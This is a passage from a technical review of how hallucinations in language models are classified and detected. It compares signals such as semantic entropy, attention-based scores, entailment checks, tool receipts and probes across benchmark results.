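| Misattribution | Intrinsic if the text gives the right link, extrinsic if it is silent | Intrinsic against a supplied text, extrinsic against training data | Factuality, and also faithfulness if there is a supplied text | The same error changes class with the text |
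| Misinterpretation | No clear place | Perhaps intrinsic, if the model misread the input | Faithfulness | A true answer to another question need not contradict anything |
| Incomplete information | No place | No clear place | Faithfulness, if leaving a request unmet counts | The answer contains no claim to compare with the source |

Authors have to make awkward choices when they classify the cases in the lower rows. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a model asked to define "sadduction" defined "Sadducee". They class the answer as extrinsic, although its obvious fault is that it defines a different word. They have no class for omissions, but Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, classes the omission of crucial details from a document as intrinsic.

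One of the NeurIPS citations may show how the revised meaning excludes some fabrications. It refers to a computer vision paper that doesn't exist, and the same false reference appears in an early version of another research paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned it there. If so, the model reproduced its training data, and under Bang and colleagues' definition the citation is a factual error but not a hallucination. (The authors of the NeurIPS paper could also have copied it themselves.)

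Testing whether a detector transfers from intrinsic to extrinsic errors therefore doesn't test whether it transfers from misattribution to fabrication. In the original sense of the terms, the same calcium-channel answer changes from intrinsic to extrinsic if the user's leaflet doesn't discuss how aspirin works.

Two of the tests in HalluLens come closer to separating fabrication from other false answers. One asks short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and the other asks about animals, products and other things that don't exist. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 45% of the Wikipedia questions it attempted and accepted the nonexistent things as real 42% of the time. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 78% and 30%. A model can therefore do poorly on one test and fairly well on the other, but how often it refuses to answer also affects the results. Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 7% of the nonexistent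 things, but it refused 57% of the Wikipedia questions.

### Whether omissions and off-question answers are hallucinations

Several classifications count both. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts an answer as a faithfulness hallucination if it leaves any requirement of the query unaddressed. *HAD* (2025), a scheme with eleven categories, includes doing a different task from the one requested. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest definition, which includes any misleading medical content that a model generates.

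The argument for counting them is that a true but incomplete answer puts the patient on blood thinners in as much danger as a false one, and can be harder for a reader to question. One scientist in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely wouldn't know when the model had ignored an important section.

The argument against counting omissions as hallucinations is that they are a different kind of failure. Martin-Boyle and colleagues put hallucinations, incomplete answers and misread questions in separate categories. They distinguish incorrect from incomplete answers partly because false claims need verification, while incomplete answers need prompts or tools that draw out more detail. Van Deemter treats omission as a failure to tell "the whole truth", but reserves the word hallucination for output that doesn't follow from the input.

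Omission is also a matter of degree, since every answer leaves something out and a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source. Whether an omission matters depends on the reader, while a false date is false for everyone. For example, "Penicillin kills bacteria" might be enough for a child but not for a pharmacist. This difference is a good reason to keep omissions separate from false claims, but it doesn't justify ignoring them when detecting hallucinations.

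A detector can seem to transfer badly because two datasets define hallucination differently. Suppose one dataset labels "Penicillin kills bacteria" as sound because it is true, while MedHallu labels it as a hallucination because it is incomplete. A detector that learned the first dataset perfectly would accept the answer, which would be a miss on MedHallu. Its score would fall even if it could recognise incomplete answers, because it was trained to accept them.

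### Labels across benchmarks and annotators

Existing benchmarks use many incompatible sets of labels. Belikova and Rykov divide the benchmarks into three groups. Some, such as HaluEval, mark an answer only as hallucinated or not, so they can't show which types a detector misses. Others label how the answer relates to the evidence, such as RAGTruth, which separates conflicts with a document from "baseless" additions and grades each as evident or subtle. The rest describe the form of the error. FAVA-Bench has labels for entity, relation, contradictory, invented, subjective and unverifiable errors, while FELM separates knowledge and reasoning errors from irrelevant answers.

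Belikova and Rykov call the matches between these categories "many-to-many". For example, RAGTruth's baseless information overlaps with both "invented" and "unverifiable" in FAVA-Bench. An invented trial would fit either label, while a real trial that the annotator couldn't find would fit only "unverifiable". None of the category names Belikova and Rykov list refers to omission, so those benchmarks are of little use for testing transfer to incomplete answers.

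Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In "It blocks calcium channels in immune cells", one person might mark "calcium channels" and another the whole clause. Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on 154 English outputs by comparing each annotator's marks with those of the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.65 for the characters marked, but only 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly.

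Figures on agreement about type are much rarer. The best available come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose two annotators labelled 48 numbers as traceable, wrong source, not found or not a claim, and agreed on 45. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.56.

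Even the figure of 0.89 is weak evidence about fabrication, because the first annotator marked only two numbers as "not found" in the whole sample of 72 from which the 48 came. The two annotators therefore had almost no chance to disagree about whether a number was missing or misplaced. That distinction is the closest this study comes to separating fabrication from misattribution.

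## Which errors each kind of detection signal can register

A detector can catch an error only if the error changes something the detector measures. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree, so it misses a false claim that the model makes every time. Studies that compare detectors have found several similar blind spots, but these blind spots match the four types of hallucination only loosely. The type of error often matters less to detection than whether the error varies across repeated answers, how long the answer is, and whether the model had a source text to work from.

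### What each signal measures

Some signals come from the model that wrote the answer. When the model has no settled answer, asking it the same question repeatedly produces answers with different meanings. Its token probabilities are low when several continuations were plausible, either because it was unsure of a fact or because there were several good ways to phrase it. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one, so weak attention to a supplied text may mean that the model relied on memory instead.

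Other signals compare the answer with something outside it. An entailment classifier compares it with a source, and a lookup checks whether a named study, person or web page exists. A relevance check compares the answer with the question, as KnowHalu's first step does. A checklist sets out what a full answer must contain.

Suppose a user pastes in a leaflet that explains cyclooxygenase, lists doses and mentions no trials, then asks how aspirin reduces inflammation. If a model gave the four wrong answers from the start of this report, the signals should respond roughly like this:

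| Signal | Invented trial | Answer about doses | "It reduces swelling" | Calcium channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across repeated answers | Warning if the details change | None if the model always misreads the question | None if every answer is equally vague | Warning only if the mechanism changes |
| Token probability | Warning if the figures were a close call | Usually none | Usually none | Warning if the mechanism was a close call |
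| Attention to the input | Possible warning | Possible warning | Unclear | Possible warning |
| Entailment against the leaflet | Warning: unsupported | None: the leaflet lists doses | None: it follows from the leaflet | Warning: contradicted |
| Lookup of named things | Warning: no such trial | None | None | None: everything named exists |
| Relevance to the question | Warning: no mechanism given | Warning | Depends how strict the check is | None |
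| Checklist that requires cyclooxygenase | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |

These are predictions based on how the signals work, not test results. The answer with the invented trial fails the last two checks only because it never explains how aspirin works. "Aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase, as a 2021 trial of 4,300 patients showed" would pass both even though the trial doesn't exist. The checklist flags all four answers, but whoever writes it must already know the right answer.

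### How semantic entropy responds to different errors

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers, group them by meaning and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups. They judge meaning in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group when the question is about France's capital. In the simpler version, p is each group's share of the ten answers, while the full version calculates p from the probabilities the model gave those answers.

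Suppose a user asks how many patients took part in the 2021 aspirin trial, which doesn't exist, and the model makes up a number each time.

| Number given | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 2,150 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 860 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 312 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The total is about 1.70, and the highest possible score for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30. The score is high because nothing the model learned strongly favours one number, so its answers vary.

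Suppose a model has incorrectly learned that aspirin blocks calcium channels and gives that answer in all ten samples. The entropy of its answers is 0. If a second model answers cyclooxygenase eight times and calcium channels twice, the entropy is 0.50. The second model gets a higher warning score than the first, even though its usual answer is correct.

Semantic entropy therefore detects arbitrary answers, whatever type of error they contain. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model was asked several times what the protein STARD10 does and linked it to a different process each time, including cell growth, cell movement and the exchange of DNA between chromosomes. These processes are all real, so the errors are misattributions in this report's terms, and semantic entropy caught them because they varied. If the model had memorised an invented trial from a bad source and repeated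 it in every answer, the score would be 0.

Differences in detail can also raise the score. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the answers in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day. For the same reason, it would flag a model that sometimes answers "It reduces swelling" and sometimes adds the mechanism, but not a model that always leaves the mechanism out.

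Semantic entropy is also a property of the question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In its basic form, it therefore can't separate right from wrong answers on a dataset like MedHallu, where a separate generator wrote the wrong answers. If each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, the two sets of scores are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. To judge a given answer, the detector has to compare it with the sampled ones. Farquhar and colleagues do this for biographies by splitting them into claims and writing questions that each claim would answer. They then sample three new answers to each question and group them with the original claim.

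### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method isn't meant for errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They drew 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question that a model got wrong, and classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using four models and two datasets.

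| Signal | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. If every error has an entropy of 0, an error can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. If 70% of correct answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The results for the other two signals are more informative because both still did worse without using repeated answers. Probes on the model's hidden states also lost accuracy but stayed well above chance.

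This comparison uses the same datasets throughout and only natural errors, so differences in subject or in the origin of the errors can't explain the gap. But it doesn't compare fabrication with misattribution. Wrong answers to trivia questions usually name a real person or thing, so both groups are probably mostly misattributions. A detector can therefore do well on some misattributions and fail on others.

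Repeated errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

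### Errors against a supplied text

Repeated answers can also agree because the model misuses a text the same way each time. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six open-weight models separately on extrinsic and intrinsic errors. They used Wikipedia questions and questions about things that don't exist for extrinsic errors, and passages that lacked the answer, contradicted well-known facts or contradicted themselves for intrinsic errors.

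Hajji and colleagues compared sampling methods with RAUQ, which combines token probability with attention. For each token t, RAUQ computes a confidence cₜ = αpₜ + (1 − α)aₜcₜ₋₁, where pₜ is the token's probability, aₜ is an attention weight and α sets the balance between them. Low confidence across the answer gives a high warning score. In the original method, aₜ is the attention paid to the previous token. They also tried the average attention paid to the user's input.

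Semantic entropy did best on the extrinsic datasets, and the attention methods on the intrinsic ones. The paper charts this split and gives scores for one intrinsic case, Qwen2.5-7B on self-contradictory passages, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, the original RAUQ 0.71, and the version with attention to the input 0.72. The gap almost disappears when all the datasets are pooled, with semantic entropy scoring 0.75 to 0.80 across the six models and the original RAUQ 0.77 to 0.80.

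These figures are weak evidence that attention to the input is what matters. Using it instead of attention to the previous token raised the AUROC by only 0.01, and Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise the AUROC on the same benchmarks. It's also unclear why the new version works. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over a 500-token passage is at most 0.002. The formula then depends almost entirely on token probability, yet perplexity, a standard measure of average token probability, scored only 0.50.

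The intrinsic sets include fabrications too, because a model can make up an answer when the passage lacks one. The two groups also differ in task, since only the intrinsic questions come with a passage.

A larger comparison found the same weakness in semantic entropy but didn't find RAUQ better. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older models (two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral). The table gives average AUROCs for some of these scores.

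| Score | Answers from a supplied text (RAGTruth) | Wikipedia questions | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Original RAUQ | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Average token probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Attention of each token to itself | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

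Semantic entropy was worse at detecting errors about nonexistent things, which are fabrications, than errors on Wikipedia questions, which are mostly false claims about real things. This is evidence against the idea that semantic entropy mainly detects fabrication. But the tasks also differ in what counts as an error, which in the last column is failing to say that the thing doesn't exist.

On RAGTruth, answer length alone detected hallucinations about as well as the best detection scores. Among Llama 2 13B's answers, 27% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Whole-answer probability may have beaten average token probability on this dataset because it shrinks with every added token. When Agnimo and colleagues compared answers of similar length, whole-answer probability still detected hallucinations for Mistral but was near or below chance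 for both Llama models. A detector that appears to register unsupported claims can therefore be partly registering answer length.

RAGTruth also allows a cleaner comparison of error types, because its annotators marked conflicts with the text separately from baseless additions. Agnimo and colleagues used the same 1,959 answers per model and changed only which type counted as an error. Each model's best score was higher on conflicts (0.68 to 0.75) than on baseless additions (0.58 to 0.68). Scores that did well on one type mostly did well on the other, with rank correlations of 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93 for the three models.

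That agreement is partly due to overlap between the two tests. Depending on the model and error type, 29% to 59% of the answers with one type of error also had the other, so they counted as errors in both tests. Still, changing the task mattered far more. When the model stayed the same and the dataset changed, agreement between rankings averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 on a stricter scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

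### Entailment in both directions

An incomplete answer can still follow from its source, so an entailment classifier detects the omission only if it also tests whether the full explanation follows from the answer.

Agnimo and colleagues used AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another, to check whether a reference supported the answer and whether the answer covered the reference. On RAGTruth, the support check had an AUROC of 0.71 and the coverage check had 0.56. This makes sense because RAGTruth's annotators marked claims that conflicted with the text or went beyond it, not omissions. On the Wikipedia questions, the coverage check had an AUROC of 0.90 with the short reference answer but only 0.51 with the whole Wikipedia page, because a short answer can't cover a page whether it is right or wrong.

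A coverage check therefore needs a checklist of only what the question requires as its reference. The 0.90 figure also overstates how well such a check would work in practice, because the judge that labelled the answers used the same reference answers.

### Irrelevant, incoherent and unfinished answers

Some detectors measure the shape of a model's activations. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested them on errors that other comparisons leave out. They used a template to write answers about multiplication, the years of historical events and counting words, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then altered the answers and fed them to Llama 3.1 8B.

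An incorrect answer had the wrong number. An irrelevant one answered a different question than the one in the prompt. An incoherent one repeated itself with different numbers, and an incomplete one stopped early. Three scores were computed for each answer.

- **Hidden score** is (1/m) log det(HHᵀ), where H holds the activations for m tokens. It is higher when the tokens' activations point in more varied directions.
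- **Matrix entropy** measures how evenly the variation is spread across those directions.
- **Attention score** is the average logarithm of the attention that each token pays to itself.

For all three, a higher value is supposed to indicate a hallucination. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each error, with the three subjects combined:

| Metric | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete |
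|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The hidden score separates incoherent answers from sound ones almost perfectly, but it rates the incoherent ones as sounder. This is probably because incoherent answers repeat sentences, which produces similar activations and shrinks the determinant. Each figure is the best from any of the model's 32 layers, so no layer ranked incoherent answers correctly.

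Averaging across the two error types would hide this. If a test set had equal numbers of irrelevant and incoherent answers, the hidden score's overall AUROC would be at most about 0.49, so the score would look like guessing even though it strongly separates each type from sound answers.

The study offers only limited evidence about misinterpretation and incomplete information in ordinary use, because its irrelevant answers repeat the wrong question word for word and its incomplete ones break off mid-sentence. An answer that leaves out information but is still a complete sentence, such as "It reduces swelling", might not affect any of these scores. Length may also explain part of the results, since matrix entropy can reach higher values in longer answers. The incoherent answers were longer than the sound ones, and the incomplete ones were shorter.

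Detection varied widely by subject even when the type of error stayed the same. The hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on wrong multiplication answers, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting. Its AUROC on all three together was only 0.57, because its values differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies whose number they had changed slightly. For the mildest errors, this raised the combined AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96.

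### Looking up a record

A lookup doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email search. The software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for each call, recording which tool ran and what it returned. The model can't forge a receipt, so the system can check the agent's claims against the receipts.

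Basu planted six types of error in 1,200 agent responses, 200 of each type, and added 600 responses without errors. The table shows how often four methods caught each type.

| Planted error | Receipts | Comparing two answers | Trained classifier | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% | 65% | 20% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 52% | 71% | 45% |
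| Wrong fact from a result | 89.1% | 41% | 68% | 30% |
| Inference stated as a fact | 82.3% | 55% | 72% | 15% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 35% | 60% | 25% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% | 58% | 12% |

The receipt system's highest and lowest detection rates were both for fabrications. It has a complete list of its own tool calls, so if the model claims a call that has no receipt, that call never happened. But to check a cited web page, the system has to fetch the page again, which can fail if the site blocks the request or the page has changed.

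Comparing two answers caught only 38% of the invented tool calls and wrongly flagged 12% of the error-free responses, compared with 4% for receipts. But Basu planted the errors, so the test doesn't show whether a model that made them itself would repeat or vary them.

Small differences in the table aren't reliable. With equal numbers of each type, the receipt system's overall figure should be 87%, but the paper reports 91%. For pattern matching, it should be about 25%, but the paper reports 35%. The large gap between receipts and the other methods is more convincing, at least for planted errors.

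A record, such as a set of receipts, can also reveal results that the agent obtained but never mentioned. Basu's six error types didn't include this kind of omission.

### Matching signals to causes

The four types don't predict well which signal will work, so another option is to sort errors by cause. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, distinguish four causes: the model may lack the knowledge, have learned something false, follow a misleading association in the question, or reason differently each time. They expect uncertainty scores to help detect errors from missing knowledge and unstable reasoning, and outside evidence to help detect errors from false knowledge.

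One proposed detector for misleading associations removes the most influential keyword and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. In one example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because it links Clapton more strongly with Warner Bros. When the model is wrong, removing the misleading keyword often leads it to the right answer, whereas a model that was already right usually just becomes less certain.

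| Method | Scientists | Scientists, facts known | Trivia | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck, a checker that uses evidence | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

These AUROCs are for Llama 3.1 8B. Misleading associations caused 35% of the errors on the full set of questions about scientists and 57% on the questions where tests showed that the model knew the facts. Keyword removal did better on the second set, which fits the theory. MiniCheck did best on both, but it had the scientists' full profiles to check against.

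Other results fit this pattern poorly. Misleading associations caused only 11% of the trivia errors, and false knowledge caused 48%, so outside evidence should have done best there. But keyword removal did better, and scored higher than it did on any of the other sets. On maths problems, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.79 and semantic entropy 0.50, although both measure disagreement between repeated answers. How a method measures a signal can therefore matter as much as which signal it measures. Keyword removal also had an advantage over the other three methods in the table, because Tong and colleagues trained its classifier on labelled right and wrong answers.

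Trained only on the questions about scientists, the same detector worked well on similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.93. All the questions had the same design, so this is only weak evidence of how well it would detect another type of error.

### What a blind spot means before training

If a signal has the same distribution for incomplete answers as for sound ones, so will any score computed from it, and the AUROC will be 0.5 regardless of the classifier or the number of training examples. For example, training on thousands of incomplete answers wouldn't help a detector that only looks up names to flag "It reduces swelling", which contains no name. The detector needs another signal, such as a checklist.

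A different problem arises when a signal rises for one type of hallucination and falls for another. A detector trained on Yeats and colleagues' irrelevant answers would learn to flag high hidden scores, so it would rate incoherent answers, which have low scores, as the safest. In this case, training on both types could help, because the classifier could learn to flag both unusually high and unusually low scores.

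A poor transfer result doesn't show which of these problems is responsible. One way to find out is to train a second detector on the missed type, using the same signal, and test it on new examples of that type. If it succeeds, the signal contained the information needed to detect that type, and the first detector hadn't learned to use it. If its score stays near 0.5 despite plenty of training examples, the signal probably lacks that information.

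## Inventing an answer and misremembering one inside the model

A model can give a wrong answer because it has learned almost nothing about the subject, or because it has learned a lot and draws on the wrong part. The two answers may read equally well but involve different patterns of activation inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that detectors caught guesses about unfamiliar people well and false answers about familiar people poorly. This is one of the closest published comparisons to one between fabrication and misattribution, but its two classes don't match those types. The researchers also mostly measured how hard each class is to detect, not whether a detector trained on one works on the other.

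### How a model recalls a fact

Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete such prompts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. Each layer adds two terms to a token's activations: h_new = h_old + a + m. The attention term, a, brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term, m, is computed for each token separately.

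The early feed-forward layers first build a description of the subject at the last token of its name. When Geva and colleagues converted these activations into words, the top words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, armor and Stark. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's description. The team saw this last step in about 70% of the predictions.

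They located these steps by blocking attention from the prompt's last token to earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had the largest effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35% to 45%.

Other models may work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the same reliance on early feed-forward parts in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models. Both studies looked at facts the models got right, so they don't show what happens when the answer is wrong.

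### Unfamiliar and familiar people

Cheang and colleagues illustrate two ways recall can go wrong. A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, not Honolulu, because so many texts mention Obama and Chicago together. In this second case, the model has a detailed internal description of Obama but retrieves the wrong fact from it, whereas it has almost nothing to retrieve about Johnston.

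They call an answer like "Chicago" an associated hallucination and one like "Portland" an unassociated hallucination. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. Obama taught law there but went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Massachusetts.)

The team built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete them. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where p is an answer's probability before blocking, q is its probability afterwards, and m is the average of the two.

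Suppose only two answers are possible. The divergence is 0.19 if blocking cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2, but about 0.002 if it cuts that of "Portland" from 0.3 to 0.25. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Class | LLaMA | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
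| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but the share depends heavily on how well known the person in the question is. The team sorted people into three bands by Wikipedia page views. In the lowest band, 1% of LLaMA's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. In the highest band, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors.

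### How well detectors caught each class

Cheang and colleagues trained one probe on the subject's activations, one on the attention to the subject, and one on the activations at the final token. They also tested the probability of the answer's tokens and the subject's page views. The table gives AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
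|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Final-token activations | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.89, not 0.81, for the Mistral probe on subject activations.) A method that compares five sampled answers showed a similar gap. Its AUROC was about 0.62 on associated hallucinations and 0.84 on unassociated ones.

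At a threshold of 0.5, LLaMA's final-token probe for unassociated hallucinations caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. The probe for associated hallucinations caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%.

The paper concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling what it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. They still carry some information about truth even when the model draws on strong associations, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance.

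None of these figures measures transfer, because the team trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one class, then tested it on new examples of that same class. When they trained on a mixture of both classes, the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. They attribute this drop to the associated examples, but the mixture still had only 1,000 hallucinations, so it also contained fewer unassociated ones.

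The only test across classes measured refusals instead of using detectors. The team fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions that had produced one class of hallucination, while keeping its answers to questions it had got right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of new questions from that class but only 28% from the associated class, which was no higher than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused 33% of new questions from that class and 23.5% from the unassociated class.

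This test is cleaner than most because it used the same four kinds of question and naturally occurring errors throughout. But the people in the questions differed, since unassociated hallucinations mostly concern obscure people. A model could learn to refuse questions about obscure people without learning anything about false answers. Page views alone, which don't depend on the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations.

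### What the labels build in

The labels depend on how strongly an answer relies on the subject, so any detector that picks up this reliance will do better on unassociated hallucinations, even if it does not detect whether the answer is true.

A simple case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of the correct answers lie above the threshold, and right and wrong answers on the same side of it have the same distribution of divergences. Suppose also that a detector treats lower divergence as a sign of hallucination. It ranks an unassociated hallucination as more suspect than every correct answer above the threshold and, on average, half of those below it, so its AUROC is 0.75. The same reasoning gives 0.25 for associated hallucinations, so the labelling rule alone produces a gap of 0.5.

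Cheang and colleagues accept that the attention result is to be expected, given their labels. They reply that disturbing the subject's activations, or those at the last token, also strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, and affected unassociated hallucinations less. They call this independent validation, but it is only partly independent because attention is the only route from the subject's tokens to the last token. If blocking that route changes an answer a lot, disturbing the information that travels along it should too.

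The measurements of the subject's activations are better evidence, because they don't involve blocking or the answer. The activations were about the same size for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations in LLaMA's middle layers. The page-view figures add evidence from outside the model.

An experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the problem by setting the strength of the association in the training data. The researchers varied how reliably a surname determined an attribute, then asked the models about people who did not appear in that data. As the association grew stronger, the models' invented answers followed it more often, and detectors did consistently worse. Strong associations can therefore make errors harder to detect even when the labels don't depend on attention.

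In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how much a similar overlap between label and score inflated another comparison. They sorted wrong answers by whether three samples agreed, then used disagreement between the samples as the detector. Its AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 higher on varying errors than on repeated ones, but the label and the score measured almost the same thing. When they kept the labels but scored the responses by differences in meaning, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.26, though it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. A comparable check on associated and unassociated hallucinations would show how much of the gap between those two types remains.

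### How far the classes match fabrication and misattribution

"Obama was born in Chicago" is both an associated hallucination and a misattribution, and a made-up father for an obscure person is both an unassociated hallucination and a fabrication. Other combinations are possible too, because the classes describe how the model arrived at an answer, while the four types describe what is wrong with the text.

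| Type | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | An invented paper whose title uses a famous researcher's usual topics | An invented father for an obscure person |
| Misattribution | Obama born in Chicago | A real city wrongly given as an obscure person's birthplace |

These examples show what each combination would look like. Classifying real model answers would require blocking attention and measuring the effect. If Brenda Johnston is a real person, "Portland" belongs in the bottom right, because the answer falsely links a real person to a real city, even though the model was guessing. The invented aspirin trial could fall in either column, because a model has strong links between aspirin and inflammation but none to a trial that doesn't exist.

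The data fit the four types only loosely. Some of the wrong names given for parents and spouses belong to real people and others are probably invented, but the labels don't separate them. Wrong dates of birth don't clearly fit any type. Misinterpretation and incomplete information hardly arise, because each prompt asks for a single name or date. The AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69 therefore can't be used as scores on fabrication and misattribution.

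### Errors despite knowledge

Another way to sort errors is by whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly, as *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) does. Both kinds of error can occur within a single one of Cheang's classes. For example, a model that says Obama was born in Chicago may never have learned the right city, or it may know the city and answer "Honolulu" to a slightly different prompt.

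Simhi and colleagues asked three models each trivia or search question six times. If all six answers were wrong, they concluded that the model didn't know the answer. If all six were right, they asked again with a different prompt, such as one requesting truthful answers or one containing typing errors. The models then got 3% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

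To check the labels, the team tried to correct the errors by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average activation for correct answers minus the average for errors, multiplied by a chosen strength. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and about 5% to 7% of the others.

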